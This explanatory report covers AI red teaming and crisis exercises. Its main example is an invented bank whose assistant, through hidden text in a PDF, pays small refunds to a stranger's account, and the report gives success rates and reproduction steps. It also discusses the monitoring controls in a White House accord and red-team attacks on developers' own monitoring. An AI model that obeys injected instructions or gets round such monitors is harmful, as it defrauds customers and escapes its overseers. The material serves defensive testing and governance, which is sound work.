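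The interviews are more persuasive where they describe particular decisions. The exercises had tested a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. One responder said commanders would not have used it on the night of the attack without the confidence they gained from Socrates. Another had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and did so. Hospitals also fixed problems with blood supplies between the exercise and the attack. These accounts connect an exercise to an action in a real emergency, which very few studies do.

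Of the respondents who attended Socrates, the live exercise, 24 of 28 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of 13 for the tabletop. Thirteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, and most survey respondents had hands-on roles for which a commanders' discussion was less relevant. Still, the result gives the bank a reason to follow its tabletop with a drill. The drill can be simple. Socrates used the Emergo Train System, which simulates casualties and hospital resources, and *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) found that such simulations can offer many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises at much lower cost.

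### Exercise Cygnus and the Covid-19 pandemic

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the UK's governments, health services, local bodies and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus. Over three days, they dealt with the seventh week of an invented influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* quotes the exercise's main conclusion, that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Cygnus also produced 22 detailed lessons, including that social care lacked spare capacity.

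The exercise succeeded in finding gaps, but the government then failed to close most of them. A ministerial committee discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 without mentioning the exercise's main conclusion, asked for a new board to do the follow-up work, and never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government moved staff to planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union. In June 2020, with Covid-19 spreading, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

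Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that knowing about the board had "reassured" him that "essentially everything was in hand", but the results of the follow-up process did not justify that confidence.

Cygnus also had design flaws. Because the scenario began in the seventh week, nobody practised stopping the disease early. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, which bring together local public services, took part. Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise eight months earlier, dealt with MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Its participants discussed quarantine and asked for a briefing paper on how South Korea had contained an outbreak. The health department never assigned the actions from Alice to anyone, and nobody completed the paper. Cygnus simulated a pandemic, but of the wrong disease, and Alice, which used a more relevant virus, had only 50 confirmed cases.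 According to the Inquiry, no one in the health department or the public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how the UK might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

The Inquiry concluded that the UK would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its exercises. This is plausible, but nobody can measure how much difference it would have made. Implementing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would not by itself have created a system for mass testing, which none of the exercises had tried out. Some former ministers defended the no-deal planning, which had brought in about 15,000 extra staff whom the government could redeploy during the pandemic. The Inquiry accepted that this planning had some benefits, but found that the work on Cygnus would have missed its deadline even without it.

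*The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* likewise concludes that tabletops are effective only if someone carries out the recommendations. To make this more likely, the Inquiry recommends that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and, within six months, a plan naming who will take each step.

The UK government has since held a much larger exercise, Pegasus, with thousands of participants. Live participation had ended by November 2025, but the government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* gave winter 2026 as the publication date for the full findings. A further phase on recovery, planned for 2026, may explain part of the delay. Pegasus again used a single disease, though the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) says the lessons will apply to other diseases. The new strategy replaces one from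 2011, which was still waiting to be reviewed after Cygnus.

### How an exercise can mislead

Organisers can write a scenario that leads to the conclusion they already favour. If a company that sells emergency support writes the bank's scenario, it can make the leak get worse every hour until the players call for outside help. Every group will then conclude that the bank needs a support contract. The European exercises raise a milder version of this concern. They identified independent evaluation as a priority, and UK AISI, which evaluates AI models for a government, helped to develop them. The exercises are therefore weak evidence for the recommendation, though it may well be right.

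The Inquiry recommends that a red team of outside experts challenge the plans for an exercise before it takes place. Organisers can also write a second version in which their preferred remedy fails. In the FlowGPT scenario, this version might give the government its own evaluators, who wrongly report that the model is harmless. If players who face that version still recommend independent evaluation, the recommendation deserves more trust.

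Deference to the chief executive is harder to see because it looks like agreement. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* cites earlier research that listed hierarchy and unequal power among the obstacles to practical exercises. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) drew on 31 exercises with US health departments. According to Chambers and colleagues, it found that some players may be less comfortable making mistakes in front of certain colleagues, and it recommended small groups of people with similar responsibilities who later share their conclusions. But a group without the right mix of roles may be unable to answer some questions.

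With only eight players, the bank has a simpler option. Before each discussion, each player writes down a decision and the main reason for it, and the observer collects the papers. If six people wrote "switch it off" and the group then agrees with the chief executive to leave the assistant running, the observer can ask in the debrief what changed their minds. A good argument may have persuaded them, but if nobody can remember one, they may have deferred to the chief executive and may do the same in the bank's other meetings.

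Players also rely on technical claims that nobody has checked. In January 2017, England's public health agency said it was confident that everything possible had been done to address limits on laboratory capacity. Its former chief executive later told the Inquiry that no steps had been taken before the pandemic to enable that capacity to expand quickly. In a tabletop exercise, a confident statement like this can settle the discussion, because the people who could contradict it are often not in the room.

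The observer should therefore list every technical claim that a decision depended on, such as "the supplier keeps its logs for 30 days", and have someone test each one. Vykopal and colleagues suggest having players carry out simulated actions, such as making a request to another team, instead of only describing what they would do. At the bank, a player who says "I would get the logs from the supplier" could send a test request during the session. The reply, or lack of one, would be better evidence than the player's opinion.

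Even a well-run exercise can leave people too confident, because they have handled a crisis in two hours with all the right colleagues present and a facilitator to keep them on the subject. One remedy is to have them make predictions that a later drill can test. If the executives expect engineers to cut the assistant's access to accounts in 10 minutes and the drill takes 50, they learn that the procedure is slow and that their estimates are unreliable, which they wouldn't learn from being asked whether they feel better prepared.

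### Language models as players

Software can now play a tabletop exercise without people. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presents Snow Globe, an open-source system in which language models act as the players and moderator. A user can give each player a persona, such as a lawyer or a data scientist, and people can take over any role. In one demonstration, a single model replaced a whole group in a tabletop about an AI incident. It finished in less than a minute, while a small group of people might need 20 minutes or more.

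A scenario that runs quickly can be played many times. Hogan and Brennen invented a dispute between two countries and gave each leader either a "dove" persona, who wanted to avoid war whatever the consequences, or a "hawk" persona, who would accept war. They ran each combination of personas 20 times.

| Leaders | Runs that ended in armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| A dove and a hawk | 4 of 20 |
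| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

The personas clearly affected the outcome, which an earlier study with a more restricted game had not found. But the hawks were instructed to pursue their goals even if this meant war, so the direction of the result is unsurprising. Hogan and Brennen caution against trusting the raw probabilities too much. A result of 14 in 20 runs is consistent with an underlying rate of about 46% to 88%. Thousands of runs would narrow that range, but they would still measure only how one model continues one story, not how often real leaders go to war.

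The moderator also made mistakes, sometimes repeating itself or inventing plans the players had not made. Hogan and Brennen used small models that could run on an ordinary gaming laptop, and today's models are far more capable. But greater capability can be a disadvantage here, because the bank needs to know what its directors would do in a crisis, and a strong model may handle it much better than they would.

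Language models are more useful for testing the scenario. Before the directors arrive, the bank could run its exercise 200 times with simulated players and read the unusual results. If the players often switch the assistant off at the first inject, the facilitator will need another version of the second inject. The runs may also suggest the kind of "what if" questions that nobody asked after Cygnus and Alice.

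Hogan and Brennen consider what players learn to be the main benefit of having people play, and the bank loses that benefit if models play every role. Simulated players also have only the information about the bank that someone has given them. They cannot reveal that two executives each believe the other can order a shutdown, unless someone at the bank already knows this and writes it into the personas.

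## Who uses the results and how the exercises inform one another

The invented bank now knows that hidden text in a PDF can make its assistant pay a refund to a stranger. It also learned from its tabletop exercise that nobody has ever tried to cut the assistant's access to accounts. Several groups have to act on these findings, and each needs different information.

### One finding for several readers

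To reproduce the attack, engineers need the PDF itself, the model version, the configuration, the logs and the number of runs. The number of runs matters because the attack doesn't always work. The payment system paid out in 3 of 50 runs, or 6%. If an engineer changes something and repeats the attack ten times, there is a 54% chance (0.94<sup>10</sup>) of seeing no payment even if the change did nothing. The engineer would need 49 runs without a payment to bring that chance below 5%.

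A release committee needs to compare the risk that remains after repairs with a threshold chosen before the test. A bank's threshold might be that no known attack can move money to an account the customer doesn't own. Without a threshold, a committee will be tempted to approve any result better than the last one.

Regulators have to judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion, so they need to know who attacked the product, what access the attackers had, what counted as a failure and what the testing left out.

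A company that buys an AI product needs to know what it still has to test. If the system card from the bank's model supplier covers prompt injection only in coding and web browsing, the bank can see that it still has to test the model on complaint emails when the model can issue refunds.

Directors need a decision to make and the name of the person who will carry it out.

The bank's payment engineers might receive the PDF finding in this form:

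> Refunds below €50 skip the check on the receiving account. The fault can be reproduced by emailing the attached PDF to the test copy from the test customer's address, which should produce a refund request in about 1 run in 7 and a payment in about 1 in 17. The repair is complete when the payment system rejects a direct request to refund €49 to a stranger's account and 50 new runs with the PDF produce no payment.

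The regulator's version would describe the whole test:

> For three weeks before launch, two outside testers and our engineers attacked a copy of the assistant that held only invented customer records, testing three threats. Hidden text in one PDF caused an unauthorised refund in 3 of 50 runs. After we fixed the payment check, it caused none in 50 more runs. The testers did not test documents that suppliers send automatically or emails in languages other than English. Because they chose the attacks, the 3-in-50 rate does not estimate how often fraud will occur.

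The board's would be shorter:

> The assistant could have paid small refunds to strangers. The payment team has fixed this, but the launch planners did not know that the payment system makes an exception for small amounts, and there may be other exceptions. Please decide today whether to launch on schedule with refunds switched off or wait two weeks while the head of payments reviews every exception. Management recommends launching without refunds.

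The board's version leaves out the PDF and the success rate because a thousand of these emails would cost the bank at most about €3,000, which is too little to need the directors' attention. The directors do need to consider unknown exceptions in the payment system.

Each time someone rewrites a finding for a more senior reader, they may soften it to avoid blame or having to deliver bad news. The bank can give all versions the same reference number and ask the tester who found the flaw to approve each version.

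### What public reports leave out

Developers rarely publish working jailbreaks, because other people could use them. Publishing one can be dangerous even after the developer has fixed its own model. In Gray Swan's competition on indirect prompt injection, attacks that beat the strongest model often worked on the others too, so one company's full report could help attackers harm another company's customers.

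Developers also keep some test questions secret to protect future tests. Published questions may end up in the training data of the next model, which could then do well on the tests without being any safer. Contracts can also prevent a company from publishing the name or methods of a supplier or outside tester.

Companies also have a strong incentive to keep red-team results private because, as *Organization Matters* points out, publishing them can damage a company's reputation. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is withholding results to protect its reputation or the public.

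Readers can at least ask whether a missing detail would help an attacker. The exact wording of a jailbreak would, but an attacker would gain little from knowing how many testers there were, how many days they had, how they defined success or which areas they left out. A company should need a good reason to withhold those details.

After-action reports from tabletops need similar care. An intruder could use a document that shows who can order a shutdown and how long that person takes to answer the phone. The bank could still publish how many corrections it has made, how many are still open and when those are due.

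### When a red team has little power

A clear report has little effect if its writers can't get anyone to act on it. *Organization Matters* is based on interviews with 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

Eleven of them described red teaming that started only after engineers had built the software, and four described work that sometimes began just before release. By then, a flaw in the basic design is very expensive to fix. One team tested an AI weather forecasting system and found a way to pause the sensors that supplied its data. The defending team couldn't repair the flaw because it lay in the system's architecture. Managers had earlier thought the red team's fake disaster reports might be good for social media promotion, but now they became furious and ordered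 the attacks to stop. Another red teamer said that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win.

Red teams were often junior and outnumbered. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an online retailer described a policy of being the second least compliant company in the industry, in the belief that regulators would pursue only the worst. At such a company, a red team could find a serious flaw that no one wanted to hear about.

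Moving the red team closer to the developers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. One interviewee said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws where the developers expect them. The bank's payment engineer can save testers days of work by telling them about known exceptions, but someone without that knowledge should also attack the product.

The sample is small, comes from one country, and includes people recruited through earlier participants. At least five participants were university researchers, and few were managers who could give management's side. The interviews therefore can't show how often companies suppress findings, but they do show that a hint from a manager can be enough, without anyone formally rejecting a report.

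A company can make serious findings harder to ignore by deciding before the test who must answer each one and by when. The red team should report to someone who doesn't lose a bonus if the launch is late. An executive who decides not to repair a flaw should sign a short explanation, which the board can read later if the flaw causes harm.

### The White House accord

The leading US developers have promised to give outsiders and directors a larger role. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

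The two-page document calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and help to ensure that it does not break into technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
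- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that repairs happen.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

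The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI.

| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | To set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
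| January 2027 | To adopt minimum standards for those controls, and to try to have independent directors meet and check its compliance |

The last commitment is the weakest because each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet its December commitment by signing a contract. If it signs on the last day, the auditor will have about 20 working days before the board committee is due to meet, which is as long as the EU code suggests for evaluating most single risks. The first board reviews will therefore probably depend mainly on what the companies report about themselves.

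The choice of auditor is a bigger problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord requires independent assessments without specifying who is qualified to perform them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Customers might then mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system.

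Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may audit could bring it business and keep out cheaper competitors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) also calls for rules for auditors, partly to protect those who do the work properly from being undercut.

Their commercial interest doesn't make the complaint wrong, since anyone can check whether the two pages define an auditor. That interest is a better reason to be cautious about the proposed remedy, because accreditation doesn't guarantee that a firm can break a frontier model's safeguards. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals bring different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. For example, an accountant may notice that nobody reviewed a classifier's alerts for a month, while a red teamer may quickly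 get past the classifier.

Desai's other proposals would help whichever firm did the work. Auditors would disclose their business ties to the developer before starting, explain their methods, state what they excluded and have someone independent review the quality of their work. They would also be free to report bad news. The accord could also require auditors, or people working with them, to attack the controls. Otherwise, auditors could interpret "assess whether the controls work" as reading the company's own test reports.

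The board committee also needs to practice for a crisis. The accord, as Mascellino describes it, requires directors to oversee repairs but not to rehearse a crisis. A committee could therefore receive excellent reports every quarter and still not know who can withdraw a model on a weekend.

### A precedent from European banking

European banks already face much stricter rules for a similar test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains how to carry out this test, called Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming (TIBER-EU). Specialists first study who is likely to attack a particular bank and how. A red team then imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems. Finally, a closure phase turns the results into lessons and repairs.

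The tests are mandatory for many large institutions. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), significant banks must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years (A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*, 2025). The European Central Bank is the responsible authority for these banks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets standards for the tests' scope and methods, the use of a bank's own staff as testers, the results and the repairs.

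This arrangement combines several things that AI companies often keep separate. The attack is real and the defenders aren't warned, so it tests their reactions as well as the software. DORA makes the bank's management body responsible for how the bank handles technology risk. A supervisor follows the process, and the bank has to plan repairs before the process is complete.

TIBER-EU also offers a partial solution to the problem of secrecy. After the test, the authority issues an attestation. *Article 14 Attestation* (Springlex, 2025) sets out what it must contain. The attestation lets authorities in other countries recognise the test, so the bank need not repeat it for each of them. An AI regulator could likewise confirm that a developer had tested its safeguards to an agreed standard without publishing the jailbreaks. This would show that the test was sound, but readers would still need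 other evidence to judge whether the model was safe.

AI developers couldn't copy the framework unchanged. OpenAI released flagship models in July, September and November 2026. At that pace, a three-year interval would span about 18 releases. Attacks on AI are also less predictable than most break-ins, so testers need to run them many times, which is safer on a copy than on a live system with real customers. A sensible compromise is to measure the attack on the copy, then stage it once on the live system, with a test account and a small sum, to find out whether anyone notices.

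### How one exercise improves the next

A company without a supervisor can get part of the same benefit by carrying results from one exercise into another.

The best tabletop scenarios may come from the list of what an application test did not cover. The bank's tabletop scenario was about ambiguous requests, which its testers had listed as untested. Directors can dismiss an invented disaster as far-fetched more easily than a gap that their own testers recorded before launch. Test results also give the facilitator realistic answers. If a director asks how many refunds an attacker could obtain from 1,000 emails, the engineer can say about 60 if the payment flaw has not been fixed.

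A frontier developer can also base a tabletop exercise on red-team findings. UK AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to uncover more universal jailbreaks, so OpenAI's leaders could practice responding to one that appears online over a weekend, without the facilitator having to invent a breakthrough.

Information should also travel from the tabletop back to the testers. When players assume that a control exists, someone needs to find out whether it does. At the bank, three assumptions would be easy to test:

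| What the players assumed | Live test | Successful result |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer can cut the assistant's access to accounts | An engineer does it on the copy, then on the live system | Account lookups stop within 10 minutes, and the assistant still answers general questions |
| Staff would notice wrong replies | Testers add 20 wrong replies to the copy's output without warning the monitoring staff | Staff raise the alarm within an hour |
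| The supplier would help at night | Someone calls the emergency number at 2 a.m. | A person with the authority to reverse an update answers |

Detection deserves particular attention because tabletop scenarios usually begin after someone has noticed the problem, so participants don't have to ask how long it went undetected. In UK AISI's July incident, noticing the problem took three days.

Sometimes a real event reveals a missing control before an exercise does. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. A tabletop in which the government ordered the company to exclude one group of users might have exposed this limitation earlier. Engineers could then have built a check or at least measured how many customers a suspension would affect.

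Reusing test results in tabletop scenarios carries risks. If a bank builds a scenario on a flaw it hasn't repaired, everyone in the room learns how to exploit it, so the facilitator should change the details. And if every scenario comes from an old test, directors will practise only for failures that someone has already imagined.

### Has AI red teaming become too narrow?

This last risk resembles the main complaint of Majumdar and colleagues, that AI companies have reduced red teaming from a way of challenging assumptions to a search for flaws in finished models. They want red teaming to start before coding begins and to include policy experts, ethicists and people who know the field in which the product will operate. They also want it to examine incentives and working practices, which can cause failures too.

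The bank's case supports them. The assistant sent clients one another's balances even though no attacker was involved and it broke no access rule. A testing team concerned only with malicious emails had no reason to look for this. A customer service colleague, asked during the design stage who is usually copied on accountants' emails, might have spotted the danger quickly.

The interviews in *Organization Matters* support the complaint about timing, since most participants described tests of finished software. Majumdar and colleagues ask what the system must never be allowed to do. This is also a good question to ask early, because the answers become the failure criteria for later tests.

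But a broad discussion would probably not have found the missing check on refunds below €50. People who believed the payment system checked every account would have said so, and the meeting would have moved on. The testers found the exception because they repeated one attack 50 times and read the logs.

A broad review is also harder to finish, because people can always think of another way for a product to harm society. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not address every risk its red team identifies, but they want it to track and rank problems, make repairs and check that the repairs cause no new problems. This is much easier when a finding is narrow. An engineer can check within days that the payment system rejects a particular refund, but it may take months to turn a finding such as "staff trust the assistant too much" into a repair that anyone can test.

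Their criticism also applies less to the largest developers than it used to. Recent campaigns for OpenAI's models included attacks on the surrounding product and on the company's own monitoring, and GPT-6 Astra's threat model covered harm from the model's own unauthorised actions. These campaigns still rarely address whether the company should build the next model.

Majumdar and colleagues are right that people need some other way to choose the targets of narrow tests. But the researchers don't show that broader red teaming finds more serious problems for the same money, and the bank's example suggests that it finds different ones. The cheapest improvement is to hold a broad meeting of two or three hours at the design stage, with people from outside the engineering team, and then run narrow tests of the worst possibilities raised there.

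### Which exercises to choose

An organisation should first look for the weaknesses that only it can find, then rehearse the decisions it would face if its tests had missed something.

**A frontier developer** needs all three exercises. Only the developer can give testers the model without its safeguards, and a mistake in those safeguards can affect every company that uses the model. Its leaders should hold their tabletop exercise early in the campaign, so that engineers have time to test the shutdown and access controls before release. The developer should also run an application test on each of its own products, since a safe model can become dangerous when it operates a computer or sends email. If there isn't enough time for all three, the developer should delay the release or limit it to a small group of users.

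**A large deployer**, such as the bank, can leave the pre-release campaign to its supplier. It should read the system card to see which configurations the supplier tested, and spend its own money testing everything it has added. It should run an application test before launch and after any change to the product. It can hold the leadership tabletop once a year, and again before the assistant gains a power that could cause harm the bank can't undo. If the bank can afford only one exercise before launch, it should choose the application test, because that test can still prevent the harm. It should also name the person who can switch the assistant off, which costs almost nothing.

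If the bank is subject to DORA and the assistant supports one of its critical functions, the bank should discuss with its supervisor whether the next threat-led test should include the assistant. The assistant will still need its own smaller tests in the years between threat-led tests.

**A small firm** usually can't afford a test like the $76,000 one in the bank's invented budget, and may not need it. Suppose a ten-person accounting practice buys an assistant that reads clients' emails. Two employees could spend a day checking it, which would cost $2,400 at $150 an hour. They would first list everything the assistant can do without a person's approval and switch off whatever the firm doesn't need. If the assistant can only draft replies, an instruction hidden in an email can still produce a bad draft but can't make the assistant send it.

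They would then send the assistant a few dozen emails with hidden instructions, using invented clients, and check the records for anything it shouldn't have read or done. In the last hour, the owner would join them to decide who switches the assistant off, who calls the supplier and who tells the clients. One of them should then actually switch it off.

The firm should hire a specialist before it lets the assistant move money, open many clients' files at once or send messages without approval. If it can't afford one, it should keep those permissions switched off.
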